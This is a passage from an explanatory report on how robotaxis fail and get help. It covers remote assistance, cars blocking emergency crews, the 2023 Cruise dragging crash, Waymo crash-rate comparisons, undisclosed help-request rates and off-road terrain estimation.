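Tesla's omission matters most because its remote staff can drive the cars. If the connection drops while a person is driving remotely, the car has to detect the loss and brake by itself.

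Aurora's answer covers requests that get no response "for whatever reason," including because an agent is busy, while Waymo's covers only a lost or unstable connection. A car that is still connected but waiting for a response, as many apparently were in the December 2025 power cut, may block traffic for longer than one that has lost its signal and pulled over. Zoox tries to prevent such waits by making fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

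### When stopping is dangerous

When a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane, the main danger is the traffic behind it. A driver going 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 105 meters to stop on dry asphalt. If a truck ahead changes lanes late and reveals the stationary robotaxi only 60 meters away, the driver covers 44 meters before braking and hits it at about 56 mph. Hazard lights don't help while the truck is blocking the view. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for cars stopped in a freeway lane.

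A railroad crossing leaves even less time. Austin's emergency workers told a city council committee in April 2026 that self-driving cars had driven through train barricades, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The article doesn't say how many cars or whose they were. A car that passes the barrier and then stops because its software can't determine how to proceed could end up on the tracks.

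Federal rules generally require crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives. That leaves time for help from a remote agent who answers in five seconds, but not from one with a backlog. The ADS therefore shouldn't enter a crossing unless there is room for the car on the far side. If something fails while the car is on the tracks, the car should drive off them before stopping, even if that means breaking a barrier arm.

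A safe stopping place on a flooded road can become dangerous while the car waits there. Hoodline (2026) reported that robotaxis stalled in floodwater in Austin in May. If water at a car's underside rises one centimeter a minute, it will rise the roughly 25 centimeters needed to float the car in about 25 minutes. The ADS has to keep checking the water after the car stops, and move the car to higher ground while it still can.

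A stopped car can also obstruct firefighters. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin and backed over a hose. When the hose filled with pressurized water, the car could not get off it. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the city's fire department, said this compromised firefighters' tactics and safety, according to The Austin Chronicle.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The worst known failure of this kind involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

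The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise's outside lawyers hired to reconstruct the crash, found that the ADS had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software therefore tried to move the car out of traffic, which would have been reasonable after a minor scrape with another vehicle. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person. The car made its final stop only after the ADS detected abnormal wheel movement.

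Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. The ADS did not register any uncertainty about continuing, so this was a silent failure. The dragging ended within seconds, before a remote agent could have helped.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later found that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay in place after a similar collision. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA in 2024 over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi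 business that December.

The recall changed what Cruise's cars did after a crash, but every robotaxi company has to decide whether its cars should move after one. Waymo's cars pull over after a collision even without confirmation from a person, which is safe only if the ADS can detect anyone under or beside the car. Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how the ADS checks for this.

### Getting a stuck car off the road

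If a remote agent can't get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Waymo promises passengers on a support page that its roadside crews will reach them "within a few minutes" and drive them to their destination. That may be realistic on an ordinary day in the middle of a service area.

Retrieving stuck cars is much harder when there are many at once. A company spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars after the power cut, and emergency workers moved two more. Waymo has not said how many crews it had, but if ten crews had each needed half an hour per car, including the drive through jammed streets, retrieving the 62 cars would have taken about three hours.

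A car outside the service area may also wait longer for help. The Almanac (2025) reports that Waymo offered no public rides in the area where the Interstate 280 grass fire stranded one of its cars, so the company may not have had a crew nearby.

Police officers and firefighters can disengage a Waymo's automated driving system and drive the car themselves. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which they had to, according to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told a city hearing that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely, but that they can't always get through. Sometimes the remote staff can't move the car either.

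Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained at the same hearing that emergency workers were becoming "default roadside assistance." According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, Waymo replied that it had added the manual option because emergency workers wanted it, and was not trying to make it the default. The company had also trained 1,000 of the city's emergency workers online.

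The training is useful because an officer beside a car can often move it before a tow truck arrives. But every car an officer moves is one that Waymo's own crew doesn't have to, which weakens the company's incentive to hire more crew. California's requirement for local incident technicians, due to take effect in 2028, should shift some of that work back to the companies.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

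On March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured more than a dozen at a bar in downtown Austin. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route.

An officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The city's ambulance service said the blockage had no significant effect on patient care.

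The Austin Chronicle reports that minutes later, four or five more Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe streets with ambulances behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars on for several minutes while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance. Emergency workers had to request that help because the cars apparently did not detect that they were in the way.

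In Dallas, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes during a fatal gas explosion. A remote dispatcher delayed moving the car by asking for an officer's identification, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary. A company has good reason to check who is giving orders, since an impostor could otherwise direct its cars. But it could verify fire and police departments in advance, for example by giving their dispatchers a private code. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in March, about three months before the OECD's summary appeared, Dallas officials were still working out how to deal with driverless cars.

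Austin's records don't give a clear total for blocked emergency vehicles. The city's public dashboard listed 248 incidents between 2023 and late April 2026, but these include collisions, near misses and stalled cars, and the city does not independently verify the reports. Waymos accounted for 172 complaints between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

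SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services during the December power cut. One of them blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire that had caused the outage. This is the best recent figure for San Francisco, and it covers a single day.

An older count suggests such cases were already common when fleets were much smaller. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, more than one a week, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The city had also received reports of almost 600 unexpected stops since driverless service began. Those figures include Cruise, so they can't be used to judge whether Waymo has improved. A fair comparison would also require counting how often human drivers block emergency vehicles.

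In a July 8 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. It rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases." A big city has emergencies every day, so a large fleet will meet them regularly even if any one car seldom does.

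The problem continued after the letter. On September 14, an empty Waymo in Austin blocked a fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway, and a person had to intervene, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026).

### Passengers who don't wake up

Remote staff also call emergency services when nothing is wrong with the car. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home from a birthday party. The next thing he remembers is Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026).

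A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger's shoulder, but a remote agent can only speak to the passenger and look through a camera, so heavy sleep can look like an overdose or a stroke. If one rider in 10,000 failed to wake up, half a million rides a week would produce 50 such cases. If one in 100 of those riders were seriously ill, calling 911 every time would send crews to 99 sleeping riders for every one who was ill.

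Not calling would still be hard to justify, because a sick person's survival can depend on a few minutes. Companies could reduce false alarms with louder alerts or cabin sensors that detect breathing. Sending their own roadside crews first would spare the fire department some trips, but it could delay treatment for a sick passenger.

### Rules on emergency workers

California has the most detailed rules. The DMV adopted them on April 28, 2026, and the parts on emergency response took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains that companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, give those workers a way to override the ADS manually, provide training and update their emergency plans every year.

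Local emergency officials can now send a company an electronic order, called a geofencing directive, to keep its cars out of an area. At the hearing in March, Waymo would not commit to connecting its software to San Francisco's messages about areas to avoid. A company whose cars don't follow an order risks permit restrictions or suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

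News reports describe the time limit for these orders slightly differently. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies have two minutes to clear their cars from the zone, but California Insider's wording could also mean that they have two minutes to send the instruction. This matters because a car boxed in by fire engines can receive an instruction in seconds and still be unable to leave.

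Even if a company closes an area within two minutes, cars may enter before then. Austin expects companies to close off the area within about 1,000 feet of a major emergency, and a car going 25 mph covers that distance in 27 seconds. On the night of the shooting, Waymo was slow to close the area and closed a much smaller one than the city expected.

Austin can't do much about this, because a 2017 Texas law prevents cities from regulating driverless cars. A 2025 law requires commercial operators to get approval from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend or revoke that approval. City staff have asked companies to join emergency drills, and the fire department has offered to run training scenarios with hand signals.

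The federal government has not yet set a comparable rule. In its July letter, NHTSA called on developers to fix the problem and announced meetings with them by the end of the month. NHTSA said in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had started drafting safety guidance and developing performance standards for driverless vehicles.

An order to leave an area also travels over the mobile network, so a car that has lost its connection can't receive it. If the car pulls over at the first free curb, it may stop inside the area that officials are trying to clear.

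## What crash rates and help requests can show

Crash rates are the best evidence about injuries, and Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to check its figures. But they leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as blocking a fire engine or driving through a closed freeway lane. Help requests could show how much the cars depend on people, but the companies don't publish those numbers.

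### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares how often they crash, regardless of fault, with its estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same places. The comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
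|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At these rates, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 182.

The Waymo data in the comparison comes from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers take the crashes that police recorded in the counties where the cars operate, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove there. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense neighborhoods have more crashes per mile.

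The researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because both drivers in a two-car collision have had a crash. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Police never hear about roughly 32 percent of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Without the correction, the comparison would show 74 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, instead of 82 percent. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows 82 percent fewer crashes, so the correction can't explain most of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

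Waymo also calculates 95 percent confidence intervals, using a standard method for counts of rare events. For 182 injury crashes, this method gives a range of about 157 to 210, or 79 to 85 percent fewer than the benchmark. The estimate for serious crashes is less certain because Waymo's cars had only about three, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, or 85 to 99 percent fewer than the benchmark. These ranges treat the benchmark as exact, so they don't account for errors in the police data or in the corrections.

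The estimate for injury crashes has been stable. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it was already 82 percent at the end of 2025, when Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles. Waymo's injury-crash record over the next 100 million miles was therefore about as good as before.

However, a month with many more crashes may barely change a rate calculated over this many miles. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month, or 6 percent of the total miles. If a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for a month, the overall rate would rise by only about 6 percent.

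### Where the improvement is smallest

Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had two injury crashes that involved no other road user, compared with 72 expected. The advantage was smaller for rear-end crashes, where they had 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the benchmark's.

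In most of these, the Waymo was probably the car in front. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. An ADS has little control over the driver behind it, but it can avoid braking without a good reason or stopping where nobody expects a stationary car.

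The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's car was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes the company had reported in Los Angeles County that year. The newspaper also found that reported crashes in the county rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. That increase mostly reflects a larger fleet, so a rate per mile is more useful than a count. The two years also aren't quite comparable, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025.

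### Checks by outsiders

The most useful outside check comes from Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS, the insurer-funded safety institute. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22 percent of the crashes met that test, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

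Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06. The result depends on the researchers' judgment, but not heavily. If they had counted 96 Waymo crashes instead of 64, the cars would still have crashed 53 percent less often than people.

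The study found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results vary more between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, although Waymo had driven little there.

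San Francisco stands out because Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. Both figures could be right, since a car can avoid injuring people and still have many minor collisions. Waymo also gives more weight to dense neighborhoods, which may raise its benchmark for the city.

IIHS is independent of Waymo but relies partly on the company's data. The robotaxi companies supply the crash descriptions, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. The other companies don't publish theirs, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox. The researchers also warn that reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

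Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on crash reports. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the cars were compared only with people driving recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of their advantage.

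*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, so it doesn't need mileage data. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, and the method works for every company that reports to NHTSA. But it can't show whether a fleet is safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

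Reviews of individual crashes mostly favor Waymo too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

### Which roads, which weather

Waymo publishes results by city and by type of crash, but not by weather. It notes that the cities in its data get little or no snow. Its published comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate one.

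The data include driving in rain but may leave out the worst of it, because Waymo suspends service in severe storms while many people keep driving. If storms made up 2 percent of human driving miles and were ten times as dangerous as normal conditions, as in the earlier example, leaving them out would lower the human crash rate by about 15 percent. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would then be 79 percent instead of 82, so the suspensions would explain only a small part of the reduction.

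Other gaps could bias the comparison in either direction. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the public mileage data doesn't record the time of day. If its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are. Robotaxis could also look safer than they are because they often drive empty, leaving fewer people to be hurt. The similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that this effect is small, since airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

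The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact. For example, it would not count the moped rider who slid in front of a Waymo in San Francisco in 2024.

Crash data can't yet show whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

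All of these figures describe the whole service, not just the software. Remote agents answered questions during those miles, staff closed roads on the map, and managers took cars off the street before storms. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The figure for the whole service is the useful one for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi, but it doesn't show how the same cars would perform without that support.

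### What a million miles in snow would show

Suppose Waymo drives a million miles in snow without a single injury crash. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the chance of getting through n miles with none is

exp(−λn)

That chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. So after n miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about

3/n

If robotaxis drove a million miles without an injury crash, their true rate could still plausibly be as high as three per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's current cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so that perfect record would show only that the cars were probably a bit better than human drivers.

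| Miles in snow without a crash | Upper bound per million miles | Compared with the human rate for any injury | Compared with the human rate for serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 | 16 times as high | 290 times as high |
| 1 million | 3 | 0.8 times | 14 times as high |
| 14 million | 0.21 | 0.06 times | About the same |

The human crash rates here come from cities without snow. People probably crash more often on snowy roads, so a human rate measured there would be easier for Waymo to beat. But Waymo had driven only tens of thousands of miles in snow by October 2025, so even a record with no crashes would fall near the top row.

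The 3/n rule also assumes that all the miles are alike. A fleet could drive most of its million miles on plowed streets with a light dusting of snow, which would provide little evidence of how it performs in a blizzard. A new software release weakens the evidence further, because the old miles were driven with an earlier version.

Simulation and closed-track tests can fill some of the gap, as can measuring events that are more common than crashes, such as skids or sudden braking. If the cars lose grip once every 1,000 miles, a million miles gives about 1,000 examples to study. But it is hard to know how many skids correspond to one crash.

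### Two ways to fail

Crashes are only some of the failures described so far. A broader measure would count every time a car does something it shouldn't, such as entering a flooded road or blocking an ambulance. A simple formula divides these failures by how they happen:

f = s + h × e

Here f is the number of failures per mile, s is the number of silent failures per mile, h is the number of help requests per mile, and e is the chance that the answer to a request is wrong or too late.

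Say a fleet has 0.2 silent failures and 100 help requests per 1,000 miles, and one answer in 1,000 goes wrong. It then has

0.2 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.3

failures per 1,000 miles, and silent failures account for two thirds of them.

An update could halve the number of requests. If the ADS then makes the wrong decision in one in 100 of the cases it no longer refers to a human, that adds 0.5 silent failures per 1,000 miles, and total failures rise to 0.75. If it is wrong in only one in 10,000, the total falls to about 0.26. A lower request rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the cars fail less often.

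The main incidents from earlier sections fit the formula as follows.

| Incident | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | s | The car detected water but slowed instead of stopping |
| Closed freeway ramps and lanes, April to November 2026 | Probably s | Waymo's accounts mention no help requests |
| School buses after the August 2025 update | Mostly s | The software decided that the car should clear the way |
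| School bus in Austin, January 12, 2026 | h × e | The agent gave a wrong answer |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | h × e | Many answers came too late |

Counts of public incidents may understate how often remote agents give wrong answers. They show 37 silent failures (the flood, the 24 freeway entries and the 12 school bus citations that Waymo linked to its update) and one documented wrong answer. Most of these cases are public because of recalls, which concern defects in the vehicle, so an agent's mistake may never appear in one. The power cut also produced many late answers in a single evening, but Waymo hasn't said how many.

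The table suggests which improvements would help with which problem. Hiring more agents shortens waits and so reduces e, but it doesn't stop a car from driving between the cones without requesting help.

### Why the companies withhold their request rates

The companies could measure h more easily than any other term in the formula, because their software logs every request. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven of them how often their remote staff step in, and all seven declined to say.

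In the letters published with Interiano's, Waymo calls the raw number of requests immaterial because its automated driving system resolves most of them before anyone answers, and says requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility argues that the figures could mislead people because its request rate changes constantly and companies have no standard way of counting. It also treats the figures as confidential.

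Nuro warns that disclosing details of its operations could create security risks or reveal proprietary information. Tesla did not answer the question, citing trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its approach.

May Mobility is right that companies might count requests differently. One might count every question a car sends, and another only those that a person answers. But NHTSA could solve that by defining the terms, as it did for crash reports. Waymo's objection is an argument for publishing more, such as the number of requests that agents answer and how often the answers change what the car does. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it wouldn't have to collect anything new.

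Security is a weaker reason for keeping the number of help requests per 1,000 miles secret, because it's hard to see how an attacker could use it. Competitors might learn something about a company's costs from that number, which probably explains some of the secrecy.

### Do 70 agents for 3,000 cars mean few requests?

Because help-request rates aren't published, people have tried to infer them from staffing. Human Progress reproduces an argument from the newsletter The AV Market Strategist that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 cars unless the cars handled the vast majority of situations on their own.

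The arithmetic allows more requests than one might expect. The 11,760 hours of work that 70 agents supply each week are enough for about 1.4 million answers of 30 seconds each. Waymo's cars drive a little over four million miles a week, so fully busy agents could answer one request every

4,000,000 ÷ 1,411,200 ≈ 2.8 miles

The true rate must be lower, because agents need some idle time to keep waits short. If 50 of the 70 were busy on average, they could answer one request about every four miles. But shorter answers would raise the maximum rate, and requests that the ADS resolves by itself take no agent time. The staffing figure is consistent with one answer every five miles or one every 500.

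The ratio does rule out remote driving. At an average speed of 15 mph, covering four million miles a week takes about 1,600 cars on the road at any moment, or 23 for each agent, far too many for one person to drive. The newsletter is also right that the ADS handles most situations, since a car makes hundreds of decisions in 2.8 miles. But the ratio can't show that requests are rare.

Comparing ratios between companies is even less informative, because their agents may do different jobs. The newsletter contrasts Waymo's 43 cars per agent with the 20 that the Chinese company Pony.ai reported in early 2025, but Pony.ai's staff may watch the cars while Waymo's wait for questions.

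### Cruise's figures from 2023

The only public figures on how often a large American robotaxi fleet needed help come from Cruise. In November 2023, a month after the dragging crash, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied online that this was how often the cars opened a session with a remote assistant. Many sessions ended before a person had looked at the scene, he wrote, and many others needed only a quick confirmation. He said the cars received remote assistance during 2 to 4 percent of their driving time.

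A robotaxi that gets remote help every 2.5 to 5 miles could also be getting it only 2 to 4 percent of the time. At an average of 10 mph, a car takes 15 to 30 minutes to cover that distance, and 2 to 4 percent of that time is about 20 to 70 seconds, a plausible length for a session. The cars sound more dependent on operators when the help is described per mile than when it is described as a share of time.

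Waymo's 70 agents would be just about enough for a fleet that needed as much help as Cruise's, so their number doesn't prove that Waymo's cars need less. If 2 to 4 percent of 1,600 moving cars were in a session at once, that would be 32 to 64 cars. Waymo's cars may well need much less help than Cruise's did. They have had three more years of development, and the company says requests per mile have fallen.

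### Recalls, news investigations and disengagements

Recall filings show dangerous errors that crash rates miss. Waymo's accounts describe in detail how its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes, although nobody was hurt. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* puts the count at six in June 2026, and Waymo filed two more recalls in November.

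The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, however, because a company that looks hard for defects and reports them promptly will have more recalls than one that doesn't. A recall's size is also a poor measure of its seriousness, because all the cars run similar software and a single fault usually affects the whole fleet.

Journalists have looked for incidents that never lead to a crash report or a recall. In June, CNN (2026) reported hundreds of cases in which Waymo's cars made mistakes or got confused, drawing on police reports, calls for service and city council meetings. In Phoenix, a Waymo car drove onto light rail tracks with a passenger inside. SFist's *Report as Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026) adds that CNN also used lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, and that many of the complaints came from San Francisco.

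CNN called its findings a snapshot because companies don't have to keep full track of near misses. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its rides. Both statements are fair. If CNN had found 500 incidents in 25 million rides, the rate would be one in 50,000, but if people had reported only one incident in 20, the real rate would be one in 2,500. Videos are also more likely to show strange mistakes than ordinary ones, and news outlets rarely cover human drivers who run red lights.

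CNN also reviewed about 1,200 of Waymo's crash reports, according to a Spanish-language summary on HeadTopics. Waymo's car did not appear to be at fault in most of them, and none of the crashes it appeared to cause led to a serious injury. A company can thus have a good crash record and still draw many complaints. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, which would have shown how crashes and complaints relate, but the bill failed.

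*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that reports like these reveal problems but are weaker evidence for comparisons than studies that also count how often something could have gone wrong. For school buses, such a study would count all the stopped buses the cars encountered.

Disengagement reports include mileage. A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes over a test car or the automated driving system hands back control. California has long required companies that test with safety drivers to report all their disengagements each year. In principle, these reports are valuable because they can record failures that the system did not detect but a safety driver caught in time.

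A company's disengagement rate depends on where it tests and how cautious its safety drivers are. A company with one disengagement per 1,000 miles downtown and one per 10,000 in the suburbs can improve its rate almost tenfold by moving its tests to the suburbs. A nervous safety driver takes over in many situations that the ADS would have handled. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over, so its driverless miles produce no comparable count.

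## Rural, unpaved and off-road driving

Robotaxi services run in and around cities, so there is very little evidence of how their cars would perform on a gravel road or a mountain pass. The closest evidence comes from small-town shuttles, driverless trucks and research vehicles, which each face only some of the difficulties of remote roads.

### What changes outside the city

A gravel road usually has no painted lines, and drivers keep to the middle until they meet an oncoming vehicle. The ADS has to infer the usable width from the road's edges and wheel tracks, which shift whenever rain or a grader reshapes the surface. These changes also put detailed maps out of date.

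Loose ground lengthens the braking distance, and so does a downhill slope, because gravity pulls the vehicle forward while the tires hold it back. On a slope that drops s meters for every meter traveled, the earlier braking formula becomes roughly

d = v²/(2g(μ − s))

At 40 mph, a car needs about 41 meters to stop on level gravel with a friction coefficient of 0.4, compared with 23 meters on dry asphalt. Going down a 10 percent grade on the same gravel, it needs about 54 meters.

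Dust scatters laser light much as fog does, and each vehicle on a dry track raises a cloud in front of the one behind it. Animals are more dangerous at rural speeds. If a deer steps out 30 meters ahead of a car going 55 mph on dry asphalt, the car hits it at about 31 mph even if the ADS brakes instantly.

Help is also farther away. A crew 40 miles from a stuck car needs 48 minutes to reach it at 50 mph, and the car may be unable to call for help. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a small off-road research vehicle, notes that GPS and communications are often unreliable off-road, so the vehicle has to do all its computing on board.

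A car travelling at 50 mph takes six minutes to cross a five-mile gap in mobile coverage, far longer than it takes to get through the tunnel in the earlier example. A company could map such gaps and let a car enter one only if it is likely to get through without remote help. Cars may also need help most often where coverage is worst, because the roughest roads tend to be the most remote.

### Judging the ground

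Object detection identifies things on the road but mostly doesn't assess the road itself. Off-road, the vehicle also has to estimate the ground's traversability, which *FLINT* (2026) defines as a robot's ability to cross a piece of terrain in an acceptable state. Traversability depends on the vehicle as well as the terrain, since a 30-centimeter step that stops a sedan may not stop a truck. It can also depend on direction, and *DGT-Map* (2026) gives the example of driving up a slope instead of down it.

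The simplest method judges ground by its shape. The vehicle builds a height map and rejects ground that is too steep or rough, or that changes height too abruptly. This method can reject passable ground or accept hazardous ground. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes how tall vegetation looks like a solid obstacle even when a vehicle could push through it. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) notes that puddles and snowfields look flat but may be hazardous. The flooded road in San Antonio posed this second problem.

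Ditches are difficult because there is so little to see. A sensor at height h, looking across a ditch of width w from a distance R, sees only the top

wh/R

of the far wall. From 2 meters up, a ditch 1 meter wide shows about 5 centimeters of its far wall at 40 meters, and 20 centimeters at 10 meters. A rock 1 meter high would be visible from much farther away.

Triest and colleagues' system first combines sensor readings into a map of the surrounding 100 by 100 meters, in cells 40 centimeters wide. A neural network then fills in the parts hidden from the sensors, such as the ground behind a bush. To train it, the researchers compare each map with a fuller one that includes measurements from later in the drive, so nobody has to label the terrain by hand. The network gives every cell a penalty for driving through it and a maximum speed, and the planner looks for a path with low penalties that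 still makes progress toward the goal.

The system learns its costs from human driving. During training, the planner proposes a path across ground that a person has already driven. Training lowers the cost of cells that only the person used and raises the cost of cells that only the planner used. The system learns to drive like the person, but ground the person avoided may have been safe.

Vehicles can also learn from their own experience. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) describes methods that judge terrain by wheel slip, vibration and sound. What one vehicle learns doesn't transfer easily to another because, as *FLINT* notes, the labels reflect the abilities of the vehicle that collected them. A robotaxi trained on data from a large truck could drive into ruts and get stuck.

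Slip is easier to handle when it is consistent, because the software can correct for it. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) measured how unpredictably two robots responded to commands over 14.7 kilometers on six kinds of terrain. One terrain was a field covered with 60 centimeters of dirt, which three days of rain had turned to mud.

The planner also has to decide how cautious to be when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose a grassy patch has a 95 percent chance of costing 1 and a 5 percent chance of hiding a rock, which would cost 100. Its average cost is

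0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

A planner that uses averages will choose the grass over a safe detour scored at 10. A planner that uses the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes will score the grass at 100 and take the detour. Both approaches are common, according to Triest and colleagues. The second planner avoids more rocks but is also more likely to find no acceptable path and stop.

A stopped vehicle could then consult a person. *AnyTraverse* (2025) describes a system that calls a human operator when it has low confidence or encounters an unfamiliar environment. In tests on standard off-road datasets, the calls mostly leveled off after the system's first exposure to an environment, though new obstacles occasionally prompted more. A vehicle using this approach would need a connection in unfamiliar places, where it might not have one.

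### Off-road experiments

Recent off-road experiments cover short distances under close supervision. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026) tested a full-size all-terrain vehicle on five courses totaling just over 1.5 kilometers. An operator intervened when the vehicle was about to enter impassable ground or had committed to a dead end. Training the vehicle with satellite images to recognize promising routes beyond the range of its local map reduced the number of interventions.

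Even a perfect run on those courses would be weak evidence of reliability. By the 3/n rule, a vehicle that drives 1.5 kilometers without an intervention could still have a true rate of up to two interventions per kilometer.

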